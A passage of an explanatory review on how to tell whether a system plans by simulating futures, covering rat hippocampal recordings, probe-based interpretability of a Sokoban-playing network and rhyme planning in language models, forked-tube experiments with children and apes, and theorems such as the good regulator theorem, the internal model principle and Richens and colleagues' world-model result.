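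According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, the activity represents alternatives to the animal's actual experience in general, including projections of past or future experience. This view accounts well for the rapid switching between arms, but it makes the activity weaker evidence for planning, because an animal might represent an alternative without considering whether to act on it.

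Other recordings connect the activity more closely to decisions. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* examined the three seconds before stationary animals set off and found sequences that differed depending on where they were about to go. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, researchers could decode a rat's choice well above chance while it was still in the central arm that both routes share. But *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* found that representations of the path ahead grew longer over repeated trials even when the rat went on to make a mistake.

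These results are all correlations, but Pfeiffer and Foster also describe experiments in which researchers interrupted the bursts with electrical stimulation as soon as they detected them. Interrupting the bursts during sleep impaired learning. Interrupting them in awake animals impaired working memory, which holds information for the task at hand, but not memory for facts that stay the same. The bursts in awake animals therefore affect behaviour. However, the experiments don't show whether animals use the bursts to recall the past or to plan the next move, because the interruption would impair an animal that has to remember where it has just been in either case.

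*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* found that animals with a disabled hippocampus could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. Taking a new route is therefore not enough to show that the hippocampus simulated it. The home well in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena moved every day, so their rats may have needed the hippocampus more.

A better test would replace one represented future with another. If researchers could replace the activity representing the left arm with the activity representing the right arm, and the rat then changed its choice, the activity would be hard to explain as a by-product. This is difficult to do in a living brain but fairly easy in an artificial network.

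### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network learned from rewards over a great deal of practice, and its designers had not built in a world model or a search procedure.

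The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. These three conditions correspond closely to the last three marks.

First, they looked for plans with *linear probes*. A probe takes the numbers *g* for one square and calculates a score for each possible answer *k*:

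$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both could also answer "never". The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of the information they read.

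When the researchers drew all the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The network extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some games it first formed a short route that a wall made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

These plans also improved without any new input. In 1,000 games, the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra updates while nothing on the board changed. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate over those updates. The activity was therefore detached from movement and from changes in the input.

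To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered the numbers for certain squares by adding a probe's own weights:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it. They did this in 200 levels where the agent itself had to take a route and 200 where it had to push a box along one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

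| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights of similar size sometimes worked too, so disturbing the network can be enough to divert the agent. But the probes' weights worked much more often, and in the examples the researchers decoded, the network formed a new plan along the longer route. The rat experiments did not replace one simulated future with another in this way.

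The evidence for evaluation is less complete, because Bush and colleagues support it mainly with examples of revised plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how such revisions can happen in a recurrent network trained on the same game. The network stores planned pushes in sets of numbers, one set for each direction. The connections between these sets encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a learned world model. When a planned route meets an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it. The network thus rejects a plan because of where it leads, which is a simple form of evaluation.

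Together, the two studies are the strongest evidence of simulation in a system that nobody designed to plan. They don't establish a general ability to plan, since Sokoban is played on a grid and the network's layers have the same shape. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

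### Rhymes chosen before the line

A language model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme first and write toward it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested which of these the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example from that study, in which the first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit".

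Lindsey and colleagues split the model's activity into *features*, components that each stand for a recognisable concept. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They could also insert a feature for an unrelated word such as "green". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that inserted words appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems. In a test of different positions, the change worked only at the line break.

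The feature is active well before the model writes the word it stands for, and changing the feature changes what the model writes. The model therefore shows detached activity that causally affects its choice of word. But a word chosen in advance is closer to a goal than to a simulated future. The experiment does not show that the model worked out one line for "rabbit" and another for "habit" and compared them. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

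Research in 2026 has confirmed parts of this picture in openly downloadable models and narrowed others. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a planned word causes that word to appear later, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", but the model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) usually produced "an" correctly. It did so less often when the researchers turned off its features for the planned noun.

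Couplets were harder. In the larger Qwen models, the researchers could change the final rhyme about 40% of the time by changing features at the end of the first line. Even without interference, the models found a correct rhyme only about 60% of the time. But the middle of the altered line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the middle of the original line did, so the models were keeping track of the rhyme without choosing the words before it to lead there.

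Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activity between, for example, lines ending in "-ing" and lines ending in "-ight", and added it at the end of the first line. Even the smallest models then tended to change their rhyme. To check whether the words before the rhyme led toward it, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in a new last word. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had been leading toward it.

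Much of this disagreement may depend on where in the text a plan is stored. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the rhyme information that probes can read at the line break. In the largest models of three families (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B), probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at that point. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of the completed lines to the other rhyme in Gemma, but had almost no effect in Qwen or Llama.

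Those two models kept using the last word of the first line. That word is a past input, so using it requires memory but no plan. Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to the line break about halfway through its layers, mostly through five *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. But the experiment shows only that the model has stored the rhyme in a new place, which could be a more convenient form of memory.

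Jacopin's study shows how easy it is to misidentify the position where a change takes effect. It first reported that two small models had a planning site like Claude's. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction that the effective position was the last token before the rhyme word, and that the same change at the line break had no effect. This undercuts the planning claim, because a model that settles on a word immediately before writing it has not planned the line.

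These results are a good reason to require a causal test, since researchers could decode the rhyme from several models that did not use it at that position. Rats could also be not using the paths that researchers decode from their brain activity. The negative results should not be extended to larger models without new tests, because planning increased with size within the Qwen family.

### One future or several

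The person at the barrier compares two actions and may expect one result from each. A single event that can turn out in several ways poses a different problem. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it can come out of either exit. To be sure of catching it, the participant has to hold a hand under each exit.

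According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, four-year-old children cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely cover both on the first trial. Some learn to over time, but some of those who learn later go back to covering one exit. Elephants tested individually performed much like the two-year-olds.

The first trial matters most because subjects can learn the response on later ones. Using one hand catches the reward about half the time and using both always catches it, so a model-free learner's stored values for these actions would approach 0.5 and 1. The learner could therefore end up using both hands without imagining either path the reward might take.

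Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, summarise their experiments with 14 primates: five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits without having seen anyone do it, but all five went back to covering one exit on later trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that there is little evidence that these animals prepare for two possibilities through insight.

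A different task gave a more positive result. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann and colleagues let chimpanzees protect two pieces of food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when the competitor could go for either one than when they could tell which one the competitor would go for.

Engelmann's team had criticised the forked tube because covering two exits does not come naturally to chimpanzees. Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that five of their animals did it spontaneously, so they are clearly able to. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the movement is easy. A lack of imagination alone also does not easily explain why animals went back to using one hand, because simple learning from reward should have favoured two. If using both hands takes effort or feels awkward, an animal might give it up even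 if it understands the tube.

*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* describes a control that tests whether children can make the required movement when the outcome is certain. Children aged two and a half received both the forked tube and a pair of separate tubes, into which the experimenter dropped two balls at once. Both tasks require two hands, but with the separate tubes a ball is certain to come out of each exit. A child who covers both exits there but only one on the forked tube can make the movement, so something else must explain the difficulty with the forked tube.

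The same distinction applies to the chimpanzees that protected both pieces of food. They may have understood that the competitor would take one piece or the other. But they may also have expected an attack on each piece, as a child expects two balls from two tubes, and protecting both would then require no grasp of alternatives. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agree in *Invited Reply* that no single task can settle whether an animal without language represents alternative possibilities.

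*Thinking about possibilities* suggests that the alternation between left and right paths seen in the rats gives even fairly simple mammalian brains a basic way to represent two possibilities. But the rat chooses which arm to enter, while someone watching the forked tube can't control where the reward comes out. A rat could therefore represent the result of each turn and still be unable to prepare for an event with two possible results.

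A system might also cover both exits without representing both outcomes at the same moment. Suppose it simulates the falling reward *k* times, with an equal chance of left or right each time. The probability that every simulation ends at the same exit is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

With four simulations, the chance of seeing only one outcome is 1/8, so the system would usually see both. At the rate the rats alternated, four simulations would take half a second. But the system would also have to remember the earlier results and treat them all as possible. If it assumed that its latest simulation was what would happen, it would cover only one exit however many simulations it ran.

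## What behaviour can prove about internal structure

A grader can often observe only a system's behaviour. Nobody has replaced one imagined future with another in a rat's brain, and a company may keep its program's code private. The levels between reflex and simulation depend on a system's internal structure, so the grader has to infer that structure from behaviour.

The same-input test can prove that a system has memory. If an investigator gives the system the same input after each of *N* different histories, and can tell the histories apart by what the system does afterwards, the system must have at least *N* internal states, or log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of memory.

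Behaviour sets only a lower limit on internal structure, though. *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States* (Malicki, 2021) proves that for every Turing machine (an idealised computer), there is another that behaves identically and whose internal states all show up in its behaviour. The original machine may have further states that never do, like a thermostat that records a week of temperatures but never uses the record.

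Simulation is harder to infer, because a system can do everything a planner does without planning.

### A stored answer for every history

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches this list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further remark, the machine does the same with the whole conversation so far.

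Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever view of intelligence is right, the machine does not work out the consequences of its replies.

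Block's machine works like Russell and Norvig's complete table of responses, which could match a planner's behaviour without planning. Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove planning unless something rules out such a table, usually the fact that it would be too large.

Suppose a system can receive 10 different percepts and acts for 20 steps. A lookup table for it needs an entry for each of the 10<sup>20</sup> complete histories of percepts and for every shorter history along the way, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries in total. At one byte per entry, the table would fill more than five million 20-terabyte hard drives, which is absurd but not impossible. Thirty steps would take ten billion times as much storage. For an hour's conversation, Block discusses a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings.

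Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A grader is assessing actual systems, so physical limits matter. But if only size rules out a lookup table, the inference from behaviour to structure fails for small tasks. With three possible percepts and five steps, the table has only 363 entries.

A system's size is also a fact about its internal structure. Block makes this point against a proposal to define intelligence as sensible behaviour achieved without an exponential explosion of search. He argues that anyone who adds that condition has already accepted that internal processing matters.

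Even so, a program's size can help a grader infer how it works. Suppose a one-gigabyte program responds well in 1,000 histories chosen at random from the 10<sup>20</sup>. If it could handle fewer than 99% of all histories, it would pass such a test less than once in 20,000 tries, so it almost certainly handles nearly all of them. A gigabyte could store a one-byte answer for only one history in a hundred billion, so the program must be using some regularity in the task.

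That regularity may be very simple. If the right response depends only on the latest percept, ten stored responses are enough, however many histories there are. Ruling out the full table still leaves reflexes, habits and stored summaries, so the grader needs an argument for inferring a particular structure from a particular competence.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument of this kind has a slogan for a title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system with a varying state *S*, a regulator that responds with an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. The regulator succeeds to the extent that outcomes vary little, which they measure by the entropy

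$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy of the outcome is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time. A regulator always heats the room when it is cold, which makes it comfortable, but also heats it by mistake one time in ten when it is warm. The room ends up comfortable 95% of the time and too hot 5% of the time, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits. Without the mistake, it would be zero.

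The proof generalises this example. Suppose a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy but sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. By using one action more and the other less, it could make the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus follows a function *h* from states to actions.

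In the theorem, "model" means only this function. The function is a deterministic policy, which even a reflex has, and it can be constant. If opening the windows in winter makes a room freezing whatever its earlier state, a regulator that always opens them achieves zero entropy without any information about the room, even though the result is bad for the people in it.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, because they choose at random between equally good actions. They also conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but this does not follow from the existence of *h*.

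John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that, according to the original proof, an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves like one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then acts on it, but it need not reconstruct anything internally. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator must store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows optimal action in all of them must contain a model of the system.

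In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove that an observer can nonetheless interpret any successful regulator as having a model. The result applies widely, but it cannot show that a regulator has a separate part that does the modelling, because the interpretation comes from the observer.

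### Cancelling a known oscillation

The internal model principle, a control engineering theorem from Francis and Wonham (1976), *The internal model principle of control theory*, does establish that the regulator contains a particular part. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says informally that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. The same holds for disturbances it has to cancel.

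Suppose a motor shakes a microscope table at a known frequency but with unknown strength and timing. Let *y* be the table's displacement, *u* the controller's push and *d* the disturbance. In a simplified version, the displacement changes at the rate

$$\dot y = u + d, \qquad d(t) = A\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$$

where a dot means rate of change and ω sets the frequency. The controller senses only *y*.

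The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the displacement, so that *u* = −*ky*. The table keeps swinging with amplitude *A*/√(*k*² + ω²). If *A* and ω are both 1, the amplitude is 0.32 for *k* = 3 and 0.10 for *k* = 10. The amplitude never reaches zero, because this controller stops pushing when the displacement is zero, while the motor keeps shaking the table.

To keep the table still, the controller must go on producing the exact opposite of *d* while its own input is zero. It therefore has to generate the oscillation itself. An engineer can add an internal oscillator *v*:

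$$u = -ky - v, \qquad \ddot v = -\omega^2 v + c\,\dot y$$

While the table moves, the last term adjusts the oscillator's strength and timing. Once the table is still, that term vanishes and *v* follows the same equation as the motor's shaking, so *v* continues to copy *d* and cancel it. With *k* = 3, *c* = 1 and ω = 1, the displacement decays to zero.

*Output regulation and internal model principle*, a textbook chapter, describes a task in which the output has to follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. The controller needs a model of the disturbance as well as the sine wave, but a running total of past errors is enough for the disturbance, because the total stays constant once the error is zero.

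The principle applies only when the error has to vanish exactly, and *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) describes the usual further requirement that the controller still works when the controlled system changes slightly. If a small error is acceptable, a strong proportional push is enough. If a sensor measures the motor's shaking directly, the controller can push the opposite way without an oscillator. Few animals regulate anything perfectly using only the error, so the principle seldom applies to them as it stands.

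The model it guarantees is also narrow. The oscillator reproduces what the motor will do next, but the controller cannot use it to work out what would happen to the table after a different push, which would require a world model.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem. If an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals, its policy contains enough information to work out how its environment behaves, within a margin of error.

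They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change. The agent sees the current state and always chooses the same action for a given goal and history. In the simplest goals, it has to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine several of these in sequence, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of their examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

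The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate that Richens and colleagues extract from the policy, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

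To see how the extraction works, suppose a robot stands on a slippery tile, where a step forward succeeds with probability 0.7. The researcher does not know this number and gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then succeed in at most *k* of 10 attempts at the step, or turn right first and then succeed in more than *k*. The robot can return to the tile as often as it needs to but cannot influence how many steps succeed, so its first turn is in effect a bet on whether that number will exceed *k*.

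The chance of at most 6 successes is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. The best policy is therefore to turn right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onward. The researcher raises *k* from zero, notes where the robot's first turn changes, and estimates the probability as 7/10. The robot never has to carry out the task. A robot with δ = 0.2 must also switch at *k* = 7, while one with δ = 0.45 could switch at either 7 or 8. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives the whole model.

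More attempts give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal, and 10 attempts already require a depth of 21. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and half that at depth 401. At depth 101, the bound for an event with a probability of 1% is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not show that the event can happen at all.

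Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the agents were already using learned world models to plan, so while the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model, it doesn't show that an agent built without one acquires it.

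The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To reach a given state at the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely. It would choose the same action whether its two options had chances of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect one-step agent do not bound any single transition probability. The bets avoid this problem because each compares a probability with a known number of attempts.

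*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for agents with fixed choices, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

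The theorem holds even if the agent cannot see where it is, which suggests that some of these goals require very little. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the slippery tile and try again. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it places its bet. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make this version of the result false. Defining goals by what the agent observes might also make it false, because an agent that always observes the same thing could satisfy such goals perfectly without knowing how its environment works.

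### Recovering, containing and running a model

A booklet could list, for every pair of stations in a country, which neighbouring station to travel to next. A reader could reconstruct the rail network from it, because two stations are neighbours if the entry for travelling from one to the other names the destination itself. But a traveller who only looks up entries could not work out a new route if a bridge closed. Someone with a map could, though people who have a map may still follow the booklet out of habit.

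The booklet helps separate three claims about a system: that an outsider can recover a model from its policy, that the system contains a model, and that the system runs that model to choose its actions.

| Result | An outsider can recover a model | The system contains a model | The system runs it to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | No, only a policy | Only if a policy counts as a model | Not shown |
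| Internal model principle | Yes, of the disturbance | Yes, of the disturbance | It runs the model to act, but compares no alternatives |
| Richens and colleagues | Yes, of the environment | As information in the policy | Not shown |

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and they say that an agent contains one if its policy determines such an approximation. By that standard, a table listing the best action for every goal and history contains a world model. The theorem does not establish that the agent has a world model in the stricter sense of one it can use to make predictions. Richens and colleagues also state that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan.

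Whether behaviour can prove that an agent has a world model depends on the definition, and researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from models of how an environment changes to programs that generate video. Conant and Ashby remarked in 1970 that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions.

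Comparing the size of the environment with the number of possible goals can strengthen the case for the second claim. The test environment had 100 combinations of state and action, each with at most five possible results, so 500 probabilities describe it completely. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent with little memory that handles goals it has never met cannot have stored an answer for each. The simplest explanation is that it stores something like those 500 probabilities and works out its answer when it receives the goal.

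Even this would not show that the system simulates possible futures, because a Free Energy Projective Simulation agent plans from a learned model without simulating them. To find out whether a system simulates, researchers need evidence from inside it, like the evidence Bush and colleagues found in an agent that plays Sokoban.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like architecture

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies mathematically what agents are, have asked whether there is a general theorem behind these cases. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question Altair (2024) quotes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. One candidate definition is that such an architecture consists of a world model, a goal and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal, which is close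 to Craik's proposal.

The lookup table seems to be a counterexample. Garrabrant replied that finding the entries of a good table may require an agent-like process. The agent-like architecture could then be in the process that produced the table rather than in the table. One could say the same of the *Sphex* wasp. It repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, but the search that produced the routine happened through evolution over many generations.

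This rescue makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for grading. If any process that gains information about outcomes counts as a search, almost everything that works well has an agent somewhere in its past. *E. coli*'s response to warmth would then get credit for the millions of years of selection that produced it. As with the car's route planner, the grade should describe how the system works now rather than where its abilities came from.

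A more promising approach is to weaken "implies" to "makes probable". *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, describes the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. According to the page, nobody has yet made this conjecture fully precise. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, treats it as a possible *selection theorem*. Such a theorem would describe what kinds of structure remain when one keeps only the systems in a class that behave in a certain way. A single strange counterexample would no longer refute the conjecture, but the conjecture's truth would depend on which systems one starts with and how often each kind occurs.

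The internal model principle resembles a selection theorem for a narrow class of controllers. Every controller that cancels a known oscillation perfectly and robustly, using only the error, contains an oscillator. *The Internal Model Principle*, an informal explanation of an abstract version of the principle, was written partly to explore this connection. For agents in general, the selection criterion would have to be much broader than success at one task. The modified projective simulation agent that Boyajian and colleagues studied reaches the best policy without predicting the effects of its actions.

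A limit on size would rule out the lookup table but not every counterexample. AlphaGo's reactive policy network is far too small to store an answer for every position, but much of its play looks purposeful because training has compressed the results of good play into a fixed rule for choosing moves.

Such a network may be unable to cope when the task changes. According to *Behavior versus structure*, also by Dovetail, agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not extend to others, whereas agent-like structure implies behaviour that generalises. The claim about structure holds only if the structure works well, since a planner with a wrong model can also fail. Still, it suggests testing a program by changing its task. Suppose the organisers of a match announce just before it starts that capturing stones now loses the game. A program that searches through future moves with the new rule could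 adjust at once, while the policy network would go on capturing until someone retrained it.

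## Whose standard of success applies at each level

If the rules of Go change so that capturing stones loses, a program that searches ahead can adapt only if someone gives it the new rule. The search works out where each move leads, but the organisers of the match decide which final positions are better.

A system's response can be a mistake only relative to a standard. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) notes that "Planets cannot 'fail' to follow the laws of nature." Grading agency also requires standards, because many tests of a level rely on detecting a characteristic error. For example, when the doors change in the four-place maze, a left turn is an error only if the aim is to reach food.

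### What supplies the standard at each level

For a reflex, the standard comes from a designer or from natural selection. An automatic door should open when someone walks up to it because its makers built it to do so. Natural selection probably preserved the knee-jerk circuit because it helps an animal stay upright when a muscle suddenly stretches. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a device's *proper function* by its history, not just by what it can do now. A patient's circuit therefore keeps its function after nerve damage, so we can say that it fails.

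History does not always determine what the function is. Suppose a harmless touch makes the sea slug *Aplysia* pull in its gill. The reflex has succeeded if its function is to withdraw from touch, but this was a false alarm if its function is to withdraw from danger. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, calls this a generality problem, because the same event can be described more or less broadly. The problem also affects theories that derive functions from self-maintenance.

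A system with feedback has a set point, which turns the standard into a quantity that the system can use. For a thermostat, the error is

$$e = T_{\text{set}} - T_{\text{measured}}$$

If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and reads 17, its error is 3 degrees and the heater runs. If its sensor hangs above a radiator, it may read 20 while the rest of the room is at 16. The thermostat's error is then zero, but by the standard of the resident who chose the set point, the room is 4 degrees too cold, even though no part has broken. The philosopher Josefa Toribio distinguishes malfunction from "mindless misrepresentation", in which a working system gets something wrong but is not responsible for it. She reserves *cognitive error* for mistakes for which the system is responsible.

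A model-free learner needs a signal of how good each result was, and this reward is its standard of success. Engineers choose the reward for a program, while natural selection has shaped what an animal finds rewarding. What an animal finds rewarding can still differ from what benefits it. A rat that presses a lever for a sweetener containing no energy succeeds by the standard of reward but not by that of nutrition.

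A system that simulates possible futures needs preferences about events that have not happened. A person whose street is closed, for example, has to prefer arriving on time to arriving late before either happens.

### Keeping the forecast apart from the preference

She also has to keep what she expects separate from what she wants. Say the bridge takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 25 if the market forces her to turn back, while the canal path always takes 15. On Thursdays, the market blocks the bridge with probability 0.8, so the expected time over the bridge is

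$$(0.2 \times 10) + (0.8 \times 25) = 22 \text{ minutes}$$

and she should take the canal. If her wish for a short walk lowered her estimate of the risk to 0.2, the same sum would give 13 minutes and she would choose the bridge. The more she wanted a route to be open, the less her simulation would tell her about it.

Separating forecasts from preferences also matters after she acts. If she arrives late, either her forecast was wrong or she correctly expected to be late and now regrets not caring enough about it. In the first case she should correct her model of the market, and in the second her preferences. A chess program with separate parts for search and evaluation allows the same distinction, but a learner that stores a single value for each action does not. Reversing the sign of the chess program's evaluation makes it play to lose, using the same knowledge of where the moves lead.

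Active inference also distinguishes what a system expects to observe from what it prefers to observe, although it expresses both as probabilities. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the risk of an action. If the two sets were always identical, every action would have zero risk, and the preferences could not favour one action over another.

### Accounts of where norms come from

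Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency.

*Individuality* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a pen and a lamp as one "workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them a unit. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, without end. A living cell avoids this regress by producing its own membrane. On this view, investigators should discover an agent's boundary instead of choosing it.

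*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy as the test, because a gliding bird travels mainly on the wind's energy and steers with small movements. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble with some cases. Except for a split second at the edge, someone diving off a cliff moves almost exactly like someone falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes in the conditions of the interaction. The system's state *S* and the environment's state *E* influence each other under a set of conditions *Q*:

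$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E)$$

An agent can also change some of these conditions, *p*, during a limited period *T*:

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \qquad p \in Q$$

The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity does the rest.

*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its interactions by its own standard. A cell's parts break down unless its other processes replace them, so the cell survives only under some conditions. Conditions can therefore be good or bad for the cell even if nobody judges them.

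The table gives the cases on which Barandiaran and colleagues try out these conditions.

| Case | Individuality | Source of the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
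| Bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the mother provides it. If the kitten crawled over to her, it would presumably be acting as an agent.

The bacterium qualifies only because its steering depends on its metabolism. The pathway from the receptors of *E. coli* to its motors would steer the cell toward a chemical that binds to the receptors but cannot feed it, because the pathway does not register whether the cell gains energy. If this pathway alone controlled movement, natural selection would supply the standard, as it does for the knee jerk. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe a closer link between movement and the cell's condition. Sugars and amino acids normally attract bacteria, but the cells move away when the concentration threatens their water balance or acidity. This favours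 Barandiaran and colleagues' reading, although a second reflex overriding the first could produce the same result.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio belong to the same tradition. According to Barzegar and colleagues, their 2015 book counts bacteria as agents but excludes viruses. A virus affects its surroundings only as part of a cell, and the self-maintaining organisation belongs to the cell. Before it enters a cell, the virus does nothing to maintain itself.

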